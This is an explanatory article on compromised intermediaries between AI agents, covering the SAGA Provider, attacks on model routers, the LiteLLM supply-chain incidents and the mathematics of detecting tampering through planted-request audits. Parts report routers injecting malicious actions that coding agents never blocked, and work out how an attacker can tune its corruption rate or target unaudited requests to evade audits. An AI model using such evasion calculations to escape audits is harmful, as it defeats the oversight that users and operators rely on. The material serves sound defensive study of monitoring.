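# Detecting a compromised intermediary between AI agents: random audits and real-time monitoring compared

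## What a compromised intermediary can do to agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for its owner with little supervision. It makes plans, runs software tools and contacts other agents. An intermediary is any service that stands between two agents, or between an agent and the model that drives it, and can read or change what passes between them. An attacker who takes over an intermediary can influence every agent that depends on it. A trusted party can catch such an attacker by sending the intermediary test requests to which the party already knows the correct answers, or by continuously comparing the traffic with the records that the intermediary stores. How well either method works depends on what the attacker can do from that position.

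Agents use intermediaries to find each other and to control who may contact them. Suppose Alice's calendar agent wants to arrange a meeting with Bob's. It first has to find Bob's agent. Bob will want to know that a real person is responsible for Alice's agent, and he will want some say over who may contact his own. This requires an intermediary to keep a register and apply the rules. Developers also use intermediaries to connect their agents to models. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how programmers put a router between their agents and the companies that sell access to models. The router keeps the access keys in one place, helps hold down costs, and switches to another model when one fails.

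The register decides whether Alice's agent may contact Bob's and hands over the contact details, and then the two agents talk without it. An attacker who controls the register can approve the wrong agent or block the right one. The router carries the conversation itself, so an attacker who controls it can rewrite what the agents say to each other.

### SAGA, step by step

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), short for Security Architecture for Governing Agentic systems, sets out a full design for a gatekeeper called the Provider.

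Alice and Bob first register by each opening an account with an email address and a passphrase. The Provider asks an outside identity service to confirm that a real person is behind each account. Each user also has a private key and a matching public key for signing data. The user digitally signs data with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the data hasn't changed since it was signed. An outside certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to that user.

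Bob then registers his calendar agent. He sends the Provider the agent's name, its device and network address, its long-term public keys and a batch of one-time public keys. The matching private keys stay with the agent. Bob signs each one-time key separately, and the address and long-term keys together.

He also submits a contact policy, a list of rules about who may contact the agent and how often. Each rule pairs a pattern for agents' names with a budget of one-time keys. In an example from Syros and colleagues, the calendar agent of alice@company.com has a budget of 15 keys, any calendar agent at company.com has 10, and any agent at the company has 25. Alice's calendar agent fits all three rules, but it gets 15 keys because the most specific rule applies. An agent that fits no rule gets none.

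Alice's agent asks the Provider for access to Bob's agent. The Provider looks up Bob's policy, checks that Alice's agent has budget left and that Bob's agent has one-time keys left, and returns the contact details with a one-time key. It then lowers the remaining budget by one. Alice's agent checks Bob's signatures on what it received and connects directly to Bob's agent.

Bob's agent still has to issue an access token that it can recognise later. The two agents first derive a shared secret by Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Let $x$ be the private half of the one-time key and $y$ the private access key of Alice's agent. The public halves are $g^x$ and $g^y$, where $g$ is a public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Bob's agent computes $(g^y)^x$ and Alice's agent computes $(g^x)^y$. Both equal $g^{xy}$, which nobody else can feasibly work out from the public halves. Bob's agent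 derives an encryption key from this secret and uses it to encrypt the token. The token contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the public access key of Alice's agent, so that no other agent can use it. Alice's agent attaches the token to every request it makes to Bob's. When the token expires or reaches its request limit, Alice's agent requests another one-time key from the Provider.

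In SAGA, the Provider takes no further part after it hands over the one-time key, so a compromised Provider cannot read or edit the negotiation over the meeting. The only messages at risk are the requests that users and agents send to the Provider, and the Provider's answers.

A wrong decision about who may talk can still do a lot of damage. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) gives an example in which a malicious agent, Mallory, offers to put together a joint expense report and gets Bob's bank account number from Bob's agent. The contact policy is meant to keep Mallory away, but it works only if the Provider enforces it correctly. Syros and colleagues assumed that the Provider follows its protocol and, at worst, observes traffic patterns without interfering. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, who worked on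 both papers, dropped that assumption in the later one.

### What encryption and signatures leave open

All of this traffic runs over TLS, the standard encryption for web connections. TLS protects data between two endpoints, and the Provider is one of them. The Provider, or a web server just in front of it, decrypts each request in order to act on it, which is called TLS termination. A router does the same thing in the middle of a longer path. The agent's connection ends at the router, which reads the request in plain text and opens its own connection to the model company. TLS therefore protects the traffic from eavesdroppers on the network but not from the intermediary.

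Alice's agent checks Bob's signatures, so a compromised Provider cannot send it to an impostor's address or supply a one-time key made by the attacker. But the signatures protect only the records Bob has signed, and much of what the Provider does leaves no such record. If the Provider drops a request, there is no signed record to check. If Bob revokes an agent and the Provider falsely reports success, a signature on that report would prove only that the Provider sent it.

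A false access decision is even harder to notice. Suppose Bob's policy forbids contact from Mallory, but the Provider lets Mallory through anyway. Mallory receives a genuine contact record and one-time key, both signed by Bob. Bob's agent then checks the key and the Provider's signature on Mallory's details, and both are valid. Bob does not sign the contact policy, so neither agent can tell from the signatures that the Provider ignored it.

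Bob's agent could keep its own copy of the policy and check callers itself. Laws and colleagues find that this would only partly help, because Mallory would still have the contact details and a one-time key, and could use them to try again later under a different identity.

### How much of the Provider the attacker controls

If the Provider ran on a single computer, the whole system would go down whenever that computer failed. Laws and colleagues therefore study a Provider that runs as several copies, or replicas. They divide it into a controller, which handles requests and decides on access, and a database, which stores the records. Each part has its own replicas and uses a protocol called Raft to keep them in sync.

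In Raft, one replica acts as leader. It receives each new entry and sends it to the others, and the entry counts as final once a majority of the replicas, called a quorum, has stored it. With 2f+1 replicas, a quorum is f+1, so the system keeps running when f of them fail. For example, a system with five replicas can survive two failures.

Raft tolerates replicas that stop, but it doesn't protect against a replica that keeps running and returns false answers. Computer scientists call such a component Byzantine, meaning that it may deviate from its protocol in any way. Raft's replicas elect a new leader when the current one crashes and goes silent, so a Byzantine leader can stay in place by continuing to answer promptly.

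The attacker in this model controls at most f of the 2f+1 controller replicas and at most g of the 2g+1 database replicas, possibly including the leader of each. Honest replicas are therefore a majority in both parts, and any f+1 controller replicas include at least one honest one. This majority does not protect Bob during the attack, because he sees only the answer from the replica that handles his request, but it does mean that the system still has honest copies of the logs. Laws and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain this control as an insider at the cloud company or by exploiting known flaws that let one tenant of a shared machine interfere with another.

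### Six kinds of attack

Laws and colleagues built a working version of the replicated Provider and carried out 16 attacks on it, nine from the controller and seven from the database. They sort the attacks into six categories. The usual remedy for a component found to be compromised is re-imaging, or replacing it with a fresh copy from a trusted image. The last column of the table shows what re-imaging does not undo.

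| Category | One of the 16 attacks | What remains after re-imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a user out of the system | The controller changes Bob's password during registration, so Bob cannot log in | Possibly a permanent lockout: SAGA allows each person one account, and the broken one takes Bob's place |
| Undermining attributability, the link from an agent's actions to a real person | The controller skips the identity check and admits a malicious user | Accounts with no verified person behind them, until all users verify again or the operator checks every account against the identity service |
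| Extracting private data | The database copies Bob's email address to a place where the attacker can collect it | The attacker keeps the data |
| Preventing an owner from managing an agent | Bob revokes an agent; the controller discards the request and reports success | Any harm from contacts in the meantime |
| Allowing forbidden contact | The controller gives a malicious agent all the one-time keys of Bob's agent instead of one | Harm already done, and the keys already handed over |
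| Blocking permitted contact | The database deletes the one-time keys of Bob's agent at registration, so nobody can reach it | Errors in whatever work depended on the contact |

The categories can combine. An agent with no verified owner is a nuisance, but one that can also get past any contact policy is much worse, because its victims have nobody to hold responsible. Data theft differs somewhat from the other categories because a Provider can copy Bob's email address to the attacker and still answer every request correctly. Anyone who checks only whether the answers and records are right will miss the theft.

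The exercise shows what happens once an attacker is inside, but it does not measure how likely a break-in is. The researchers wrote the malicious controller code themselves, and for the database attacks they put a proxy in front of an honest node to alter the messages.

### Compromise in practice

Some recent history bears on how likely a compromise is. LiteLLM is an open-source relay that lets a program reach many companies' models through one interface. Its documentation site hosts Jensen and Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). LiteLLM also offers a gateway to tools and another that registers agents and calls them, so the same product can serve as both relay and gatekeeper.

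On March 24, 2026, attackers put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they probably got in with credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran as part of its release process. In both versions, the file that runs the gateway's server contained code that looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. Researchers at the security firm Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), said the attackers chose LiteLLM because a package that sits between applications and several model companies often has access to the keys for all of them. An attacker therefore need not break into the companies themselves.

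PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists more than 119,000 downloads. A user first reported the malicious packages an hour and 19 minutes after they were uploaded, and PyPI quarantined them two hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM says the whole episode lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI did the quarantining. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image did not rely on the malicious packages.

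LiteLLM was compromised again in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that a malicious version, 1.107.0, was downloaded about 49,000 times. The hackers used a master key that the company had published by mistake in May and then removed from view without revoking. This time, according to LiteLLM, the project's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a user who checked where the release came from would have found LiteLLM's own signature. SAGA's signatures have the same limit, since a signature from a compromised party still passes the check.

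The October attack also gives some reason to doubt the assumption that an attacker controls only a minority of the replicas. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged to rotate credentials* (2026) reports that public container images, including the one tagged "latest", contained the malicious build for about two and a half hours. If an operator installs the same malicious release on every replica, the attacker gains control of all of them at once, leaving no honest majority.

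In both incidents the malware targeted credentials. To find out what happens when an intermediary alters the traffic itself, Fu and colleagues placed their own router between four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) and the models behind them. In each run the router inserted one malicious action into the model's responses. The researchers wrote 400 such actions and tested each on three programming tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs per setting. None of the agents blocked any of the actions. Stricter permission settings made no difference, in part because the agents' requests for an automatic safety review went through the same router.

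Two added safeguards on the user's side did better: a list of approved sites and packages, and a review by a separate model over a connection that bypassed the router. They stopped about 31% to 64% of the malicious actions, depending on the safeguard, the reviewing model and how the router disguised the change. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only three tasks. The zero result is harder to dismiss because it held for four differently built agents, and a field study of 428 routers had already found nine that insert malicious actions.

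SAGA's Provider could not tamper in this way, because the agents' conversation never reaches it. But the agents in SAGA depend on the Provider's answers much as the coding agents depended on the router's. If the Provider denies a permitted contact, Alice's agent has no other source to check.

### Detection and prevention

Prevention means building the intermediary so that a false answer never takes effect. Laws and colleagues do this for the Provider with Byzantine fault-tolerant replication, in which 3f+1 replicas reach agreement on each operation even if up to f of them are malicious. This replication is slow because it needs extra rounds of messages, and it does not stop a compromised replica from leaking what it can read.

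Some attacks will succeed, and detection is meant to reveal them soon, so that the operator can re-image the compromised component while users pause their agents. The attacker can do harm until then, and much of that harm remains after re-imaging, so the time to detection matters a great deal.

Laws and colleagues propose two detection methods. In an audit, an auditor poses as an ordinary user, sends the Provider requests whose correct answers the auditor already knows, and checks the responses. A monitor continuously compares the recorded traffic between the Provider and its clients with what the database has stored, without sending any requests of its own.

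## How an audit with planted requests works

Suppose the Provider refuses to put Alice's agent in touch with Bob's. Bob's policy may exclude her agent, her agent may have used up its budget, or Bob's agent may have run out of one-time keys. Or the Provider may be compromised. Alice can't tell which explanation is right, because she can't see Bob's policy or his agent's stock of keys. Bob can't tell either, because he never learns of the request.

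An auditor avoids this problem by owning both agents. Because the auditor writes both policies, uploads the keys and keeps count of the keys, they know the correct answer before sending the request. Laws and colleagues call these planted requests canary actions and build their client-side audit, SAGA-AUD, entirely from them.

Auditing with planted requests is older than AI agents. Tor, an anonymity network, passes each user's traffic through a chain of relays run by volunteers. The last one, called the exit relay, can read or change whatever the user hasn't encrypted. Winter and Lindskog (2014), in *Spoiled Onions*, connected through exit relays to decoy sites and compared each site's certificate with a fingerprint they already had. A mismatch meant that someone along the way had swapped the certificate. They found 25 malicious or misconfigured relays among about 1,000.

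Services that relay requests to AI models are harder to test, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) partly solved this problem with requests that forbade the model to call any tools. Any tool call in the response was then wrong, whatever else the response contained. Four of the 20 relays they tested returned tool calls. The researchers also asked factual questions and compared the answers with those of the official service. Differences between these answers were weaker evidence, since changed settings or a stored response could also cause them. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit that uses only questions the official model answered consistently in earlier screening. It detected all 155 model substitutions in its test and raised no false alarms in 16 control comparisons.

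The Provider is easier to audit than a model, because SAGA's protocol fixes the correct answer to almost every request.

### The four checks

The auditor first opens an ordinary user account, which also tests registration. If the auditor can't log in afterwards, the controller may have changed the password or the database may have discarded the registration. The audit program registers only once, before its main loop, so an auditor who joined last month will not notice an attacker who starts corrupting new accounts today. The program then repeats four checks. Each pass through them is an audit cycle.

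One check is to try to register another user with invalid credentials, such as an identity that the outside identity service will not confirm. An honest Provider rejects the registration. If the Provider opens the account, it has skipped the identity check or ignored its result. Laws and colleagues did not measure how well this check works, because their experiment with a malicious controller included no attacks of this kind.

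To test revocation, the auditor registers an agent, revokes it, and then has another agent ask the Provider for contact with it. An honest Provider refuses. If the Provider hands over the contact details and a one-time key, the revocation did not take effect. The request must be for new contact, since an agent that still holds a valid access token can reach the revoked agent without the Provider. The policy must also allow the contact apart from the revocation. If it doesn't, the Provider will refuse for that reason, and the check will pass whether or not the revocation worked.

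To test for forbidden contact, the auditor registers two agents whose policies exclude each other and has one ask the Provider for contact with the other. An honest Provider returns neither contact details nor a key. A Provider that returns either is not enforcing the policy.

To test permitted contact, the auditor registers two agents whose policies allow contact with each other. An honest Provider returns the details with one key, and the two agents can then connect. A refusal or no answer counts as a failure.

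An audit needs to test both permitted and forbidden contact, because a Provider that refused every request would pass the tests of revocation and forbidden contact, and one that approved every request would pass the test of permitted contact.

None of the four checks can reveal data theft, which Laws and colleagues leave outside the audit, but bait can reveal some of it. In their field study of 428 model routers, *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) planted credentials for their own Amazon cloud accounts, and 17 routers touched them. An auditor of the Provider could similarly register with an email address used nowhere else and watch for incoming mail, though this would catch only a thief who used the stolen address.

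### A dropped revocation, step by step

Suppose an attacker has compromised the controller and wants agents to stay reachable after their owners shut them down. The auditor, who looks like any other user, registers two agents, Notes and Planner. The policy for Notes gives Planner a budget of five one-time keys.

Planner first asks for contact with Notes. The Provider returns the contact details and one key, which leaves a budget of four. This step is a precaution added to the check that Laws and colleagues describe. It confirms that the policy admits Planner and that keys are available, so neither the policy nor a shortage of keys can explain a later refusal.

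The auditor now revokes Notes. The controller discards the request, sends nothing to the database, and returns "success". An ordinary owner would stop here, believing the agent was gone.

Planner then asks for Notes again. The controller checks the database, which still lists Notes as active and shows four keys left in Planner's budget. The controller approves the request and returns another key. The auditor has now seen the Provider contradict itself, because it gave out a key for contacting Notes after reporting that it had revoked the agent.

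In that last step, the controller handled the request correctly, but the record it used was false because it had earlier dropped the revocation. To hide the attack, it would have to keep track of the dropped revocation and refuse everyone who asked for Notes, which amounts to carrying out the revocation. Otherwise, it would have to recognise the auditor and refuse only Planner, and the audit assumes that it can't tell who the auditor is.

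### Who can run an audit, and how much detail it gives

An auditor needs an ordinary account and access to the public interface. The operator doesn't have to cooperate or open its logs, so users who distrust both the Provider and the cloud company can still run an audit. They can work alone or share the work, and they can start audit cycles by hand, schedule them, or set conditions that trigger them.

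The auditor has to keep careful records. In SAGA, designed by Syros and colleagues, an honest Provider rejects a new agent if its name or network address is already in use, and a full audit cycle registers five agents, one for revocation and two for each kind of contact. If the auditor accidentally reuses a name, an honest Provider will correctly reject the agent, and the auditor may mistake the rejection for an attack.

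The basic cycle tests only whether each procedure works as a whole. Laws and colleagues suggest adding checks to find the stage at which it fails. In a test of permitted contact, for instance, the auditor can record whether each registration succeeded, whether the contact details arrived, whether the signatures on them are valid, and whether the two agents could connect. If valid details arrive but the agents can't connect, the fault is probably in the network between them or in the agents themselves. If the Provider reports that a newly registered agent has no keys left, the Provider failed to store or read the record correctly.

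Finer checks can also catch attacks that the basic cycle would miss because a single permitted contact still goes through as usual. In one attack that Laws and colleagues carried out, the compromised Provider hands over all of an agent's one-time keys at once. In another, it deducts more than one contact from the agent's budget each time, so the budget runs out early. An auditor who sets a budget of three can count the keys in every answer and confirm that exactly three requests succeed before the Provider refuses the fourth.

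### Why the auditor often can't tell which part failed

In the example above, the auditor knows that the Provider failed to revoke Notes but not which part of the Provider was responsible. The controller may have dropped the request, or it may have passed it on correctly to a malicious database that applied the change to another agent and reported success. In both cases the auditor receives the same "success", followed by the same key. Forbidden contact is just as ambiguous, because the controller may have ignored the policy or the database may have supplied a false one.

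Haeberlen and Kuznetsov illustrate this ambiguity with a simple example in *The Fault Detection Problem*. Two computers each send a number between 1 and 10 to a third, which adds them and reports the total to an observer. If the reported total is 23, at least one of the three has broken the rules, since the two numbers can't add up to more than 20. But the observer can't tell whether one of the first two sent a number that was too large or the third added wrongly.

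Repeating the audit doesn't help if both explanations predict the same answer every time. Winter and Lindskog had a similar difficulty with Tor, where a network company beyond the exit relay could have swapped the certificates. Their evidence against the relays was largely circumstantial. The attacks shared an unusual root certificate, while many other relays in the same country behaved normally. The operator of a Provider can inspect the traffic between the controller and the database, but an outside auditor can't. Without that inspection, the safe course is to re-image both the controller and the database.

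### Innocent failures

A failed check may also have an innocent cause, and how likely that is depends on the check. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system of the same name, designed to find faulty computers in a network. The system marks a computer as "exposed" if it sends a message that no correct computer would send, but only as "suspected" if it fails to answer, because a lost or delayed message would look the same.

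Accepting invalid credentials belongs with the exposed cases because a network fault, which can lose a registration, can't create a working account. The remaining innocent explanations are a mistake by the identity service or a bug, such as admitting users whenever that service fails to respond. The auditor can try again with a different invalid identity, but either fault needs fixing even if it was unintentional. Handing out a key for contact that the policy forbids is nearly as hard to excuse, provided the auditor wrote the policy correctly.

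A failed revocation is less clear, because a change can take time to spread through a system or get stuck on the way. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this with eight gateways that controlled agents' access to tools. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways but left everything else working. That receiver accepted, stored and acknowledged the revocation, yet its four gateways still admitted 112 of 225 calls in every run. With normal delivery, the gateways admitted none.

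An auditor can rule out an ordinary delay by waiting a few seconds and asking again. Asking again would not have distinguished the blocked connection from an attack, because the gateways would have kept giving the wrong answer until someone repaired the connection. The operator has to act in either case because the revoked agent is still reachable, though re-imaging would not repair a broken connection. Tor's operators similarly reproduce a reported fault in a relay before they stop users from leaving the network through it, whether the relay is malicious or only misconfigured.

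When permitted contact fails, the number of possible innocent explanations is largest. The request or the answer may have been lost, the Provider may be overloaded, or the second agent may be offline. An explicit refusal is stronger evidence than silence, because a lost message can't turn into a refusal. A refusal is still proper if the budget is exhausted or no keys are left, but the auditor can rule out both from its own count if the policy admits only the auditor's agents.

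When there is no answer, the auditor can repeat the request. If ordinary faults stop one contact in 100, three independent attempts will all fail only once in a million. But attempts made within the same minute are not independent, since a single outage could stop all three. It is better to spread them out and use more than one network connection. It also helps to send the Provider other requests at the same time, such as logins and policy changes. If these also fail, the likely cause is an outage. If they go through while permitted contacts keep failing, the auditor has good reason to suspect the Provider.

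Passing a repeat test does not clear the Provider, because an attacker may corrupt only some requests. When Winter and Lindskog retested suspicious relays, some of them passed. The researchers then made 50 connections through each one and found that one relay attacked only about 12% of them. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, and none of the relays returned a forbidden tool call. The relays may have fixed a fault or behaved differently that day.

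The auditor should keep a running count of failures and compare it with the rate that ordinary faults would produce. In 100 checks, a controller that blocks 30% of permitted contacts would cause about 30 failures, while a network that loses 1% of them would cause about one. A controller that blocks only 1% would be hard to distinguish from a slightly worse network. Approving 1% of forbidden contacts would be easier to detect, because ordinary faults almost never produce a key that the Provider should have withheld.

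## How quickly audits catch an attacker

An attacker who corrupts every request will fail the first check, but one who corrupts a single request in 100 will probably pass the first two and could go undetected for many minutes. Laws and colleagues calculate how long audits take, on average, to catch an attacker. In their model, the auditor runs m checks in each audit cycle and starts a new cycle every δ seconds. The attack rate α is the probability that the Provider corrupts any given request, and the detection probability q is the probability that a check reveals the attack if its request was corrupted.

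The examples below use their settings of four checks every 15 seconds, with q = 1. That value of q is reasonable for the Provider because the auditor knows the one correct answer to each check.

### From one check to the first detection

The attacker corrupts a given check with probability α, and a corruption shows in the answer with probability q. A single check therefore catches the attacker with probability αq.

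A cycle finds nothing only if all m checks find nothing. Each one fails to catch the attacker with probability 1 − αq. If the checks are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − αq)^m, so the probability that a cycle catches the attacker is

$$s = 1-(1-\alpha q)^m$$

For an attacker who corrupts 30% of requests, s is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

Let E be the expected number of cycles up to and including the first detection. The auditor always runs one cycle. With probability 1 − s it finds nothing, and the auditor is back at the start with E cycles still to expect. So E = 1 + (1 − s)E, which gives E = 1/s. Each cycle lasts δ seconds, so

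$$\text{expected time to detection} = \frac{\delta}{s} = \frac{\delta}{1-(1-\alpha q)^m}$$

| Attack rate α | Chance of detection per cycle | Expected time to detection | Time needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
| 0.1 | 34% | 44 seconds | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 381 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 63 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes |

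At low attack rates, s is close to mαq, so an attacker who attacks a tenth as often goes undetected for about ten times as long on average. Individual detection times vary widely. At α = 0.01, the average is a little over six minutes, but about one attacker in 100 goes undetected for at least 29 minutes.

In T seconds the auditor runs about mT/δ checks, rounded down to a whole number. Each one succeeds with probability αq, so

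$$\text{expected detections by time } T \approx \left\lfloor \frac{mT}{\delta} \right\rfloor \alpha q$$

The auditor runs 16 checks a minute and in that time can expect 4.8 detections at α = 0.3, but only 0.16 at α = 0.01. An operator would normally re-image the Provider after the first detection, so later ones matter mainly in experiments that leave the attacker in place. They also matter when a single failure is weak evidence, for example because the network sometimes loses messages. An auditor who waits for three failed contacts before raising the alarm needs three times as many checks on average.

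### The same problem in stored data

Customers of cloud storage companies have long had a similar problem, because they want to check that the company still holds a whole file without downloading it. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposes testing a random sample of the file's blocks. Before uploading the file, the customer computes a short tag for each block. Later the customer picks some blocks at random, and the company has to return a proof that it can compute only if it still has those blocks.

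Suppose the file has f blocks, x of them are damaged, and the client tests c. The first block tested is sound with probability (f − x)/f. If it is, the second is sound with probability (f − x − 1)/(f − 1), and so on. The client finds at least one damaged block with probability

$$P = 1-\frac{f-x}{f}\cdot\frac{f-x-1}{f-1}\cdots\frac{f-x-c+1}{f-c+1}$$

When the sample is a small part of the file, every factor is close to 1 − x/f, and P is close to 1 − (1 − x/f)^c. This is the formula for c planted checks when q = 1, except that the damaged share of the file, x/f, replaces the attack rate.

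*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer account by the same researchers, gives the example of a file with 10,000 blocks, 1% of them damaged. Testing 460 random blocks finds the damage with a probability above 99%. A file a thousand times as long, also 1% damaged, would need about the same sample. Similarly, 460 planted checks catch an attacker who corrupts 1% of requests with a probability above 99%. The client can test all 460 blocks at once, but an auditor running four checks every 15 seconds needs 29 minutes to complete 460.

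Sampling works badly when the damage is rare. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) describes a test in which a sample of 300 out of 1,000 stored objects caught the tampering 97% of the time when ten objects had been altered. The chance of catching a single altered object is only 30%. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proves that the sample must grow in proportion to the total number of units divided by the number altered. A seven-billion-parameter language model has about 27 million such units, and a verifier would have to test nearly all of them to have a 99% chance of finding a single altered one.

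A client can protect a file against rare damage by adding redundant blocks before uploading it. The client can then rebuild a few damaged blocks, and anyone who damages too many to rebuild will probably fail the sampling test. Redundancy can't protect access decisions this way, because if the Provider lets Mallory through once and Bob's agent reveals his bank account number, the disclosure can't be undone.

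Damage to a file also persists, so a client who misses it today can still find it tomorrow. *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (2026) points out that waiting can even make the next audit more likely to succeed, since more blocks may be damaged by then, although the damage goes unnoticed for longer. Waiting doesn't help an auditor of the Provider. Each planted request tests only how the Provider treats that request, so an attacker who corrupted 50 other requests earlier in the day is no easier to catch.

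### What the attacker and the auditor can choose

An attacker may need only a minute, and an operator may want to know the chance of detection within that minute. In T seconds the auditor completes about T/δ cycles, or mT/δ checks, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$\Pr(\text{detection by time } T) = 1-(1-\alpha q)^{mT/\delta}$$

In 60 seconds this comes to 99.7% at α = 0.3, 81% at α = 0.1 and 15% at α = 0.01.

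Laws and colleagues assume that the attacker can learn the auditor's settings and choose α accordingly. Suppose the attacker accepts a risk ε of detection by time T. The chance that every check misses must then be at least 1 − ε:

$$(1-\alpha q)^{mT/\delta} \ge 1-\epsilon$$

Raising both sides to the power δ/(mT) and solving for α gives the highest attack rate that keeps within this risk:

$$\alpha \le \frac{1-(1-\epsilon)^{\delta/(mT)}}{q}$$

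An attacker who accepts a 10% risk of being caught within 60 seconds has to get past 16 checks, so the fraction α of requests they corrupt can be at most 1 − 0.9^(1/16), or about 0.7%. To last an hour at the same risk, the attacker has to get past 960 checks and can corrupt only about one request in 9,000.

The auditor can choose how often to run a cycle. If ε is now the chance of a miss that the auditor will tolerate, the condition is (1 − αq)^(mT/δ) ≤ ε. Taking logarithms and solving for δ gives the longest acceptable time between cycles:

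$$\delta \le \frac{mT\log(1-\alpha q)}{\log \epsilon}$$

For a 99% chance of catching an attacker within 60 seconds, an audit cycle can last at most 18.6 seconds if α = 0.3 and 5.5 seconds if α = 0.1. If α = 0.01, the limit is about half a second, or nearly eight checks per second.

These limits are slightly too high because the formula allows fractions of a check. At 18.6 seconds per cycle, 12 checks finish within the minute, and they catch an attacker with α = 0.3 only 98.6% of the time. A thirteenth check would raise this above 99%.

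The auditor also has to guess α, because the attacker chooses it. An audit designed to catch an attack rate of 30% within a minute will usually miss a rate of 1% in that time. The damage an attacker can do before detection is a more useful measure than detection time, because it doesn't depend much on α.

### How many requests the attacker corrupts first

Laws and colleagues do not calculate this damage, but it follows from their model. Suppose the Provider handles λ ordinary requests per second. The attacker corrupts λα of them per second. The auditor runs m/δ checks per second, each of which succeeds with probability αq. If the checks are evenly spread, the first detection comes after δ/(mαq) seconds on average. The expected number of ordinary requests corrupted by then is

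$$\lambda\alpha \times \frac{\delta}{m\alpha q} = \frac{\lambda\delta}{mq}$$

Lowering the attack rate delays the first detection but does not change the average number of ordinary requests the attacker corrupts before it. At ten ordinary requests per second, with four checks every 15 seconds and q = 1, that average is 37.5.

At these rates, the Provider receives 37.5 ordinary requests for every check. An attacker who can't tell the two apart will corrupt both in that ratio, regardless of how quickly it works.

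Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* found a similar limit in volunteer computing, where a server divides a large calculation among strangers' computers and secretly checks some of their results. If one piece of work in ten is a check and saboteurs are few, Sarmenta's formula implies that each saboteur gets at most about four wrong results into the final answer on average, however long the calculation runs. This limit is low partly because the server discards all of a saboteur's results after catching the saboteur. The Provider's operator can't take back contact details that Mallory already has.

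With an average of 37.5, an attacker with modest aims can still escape detection. One who corrupts a single request and then stops has only about a 1 in 38 chance of hitting a check. One who accepts a 10% risk of detection can corrupt about four ordinary requests, whether within a minute or over an hour. Audits therefore limit a sustained attack much better than a single well-chosen corruption.

The attacker's extra time can still matter when one corrupted request has lasting effects. Suppose the Provider drops Bob's revocation early in an attack. At α = 0.3, Bob's agent will probably stay reachable for less than a minute before an audit exposes the attack. At α = 0.001, it could easily stay reachable for an hour, even though the Provider corrupts about the same number of requests in both cases.

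The auditor can reduce the number of corrupted requests by adding checks or shortening the cycle. Doubling the number of checks halves the number of corrupted requests. A busier Provider needs more checks, because at 100 requests per second the same four would allow 375 corrupted requests.

The figure of 37.5 corrupted requests assumes that the auditor spaces the checks evenly and notices each failure at once. The formula for expected time, δ/s, instead assumes that the auditor detects failures only at the end of each cycle. The attacker then corrupts about 38 ordinary requests at α = 0.01, 59 at α = 0.3, and 150 at α = 1, where every request in the first 15 seconds is corrupted. An auditor who checks every 3.75 seconds and acts on the first failure keeps the expected number at 37.5 and, at α = 0.3, shortens the expected time from 20 seconds to 12.5.

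### When the attack avoids most of the checks

These results all assume that the attacker corrupts every kind of request at the same rate. A real attacker might only want to keep revoked agents reachable, and would then leave registrations and other contacts alone. Only one of the four checks could detect the attack, and the chance of detection per cycle would fall from 1 − (1 − αq)⁴ to αq.

At α = 0.3, the expected time to detection rises from 20 seconds to 50. At α = 0.01 it rises from about 6 minutes to 25, and at α = 0.001 from about an hour to more than four. An attacker who accepts a 10% risk of detection over 60 seconds can corrupt 2.6% of revocations instead of 0.7%. To have a 99% chance of detecting the attacker within a minute at α = 0.3, the auditor has to run a cycle every 4.6 seconds instead of every 18.6. Laws and colleagues make the same kind of correction for their own experiment,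 counting three effective checks per cycle because their attacker never tampers with identity checks.

The number of corrupted requests now depends on how common the targeted request is. Suppose ordinary users revoke an agent once every ten seconds and make eight permitted contact requests every second. With one check of each kind every 15 seconds, an attacker who drops revocations corrupts an average of 1.5 requests before detection, while one who blocks permitted contacts corrupts 120. Giving each kind of request one check per cycle therefore protects rare requests much better than common ones. An auditor could test permitted contacts more often to reduce the second number, but might reasonably decide that one dropped revocation does more harm than many blocked contacts.

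The model also treats each check as a single chance for the attacker to interfere, though a check consists of several requests. A test of permitted contact, for instance, takes two registrations and a contact request. If corrupting any of these three makes the check fail, an attacker with α = 0.3 is caught with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, instead of 30%. A test of revocation can catch the attacker less often than the model predicts. An attacker who drops the revocation might also block the contact request that follows, and the auditor would then conclude that the revocation had worked. This lowers the probability of exposing the attack from 30% to 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. At low attack rates this second effect is negligible.

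### When a check can miss an attack

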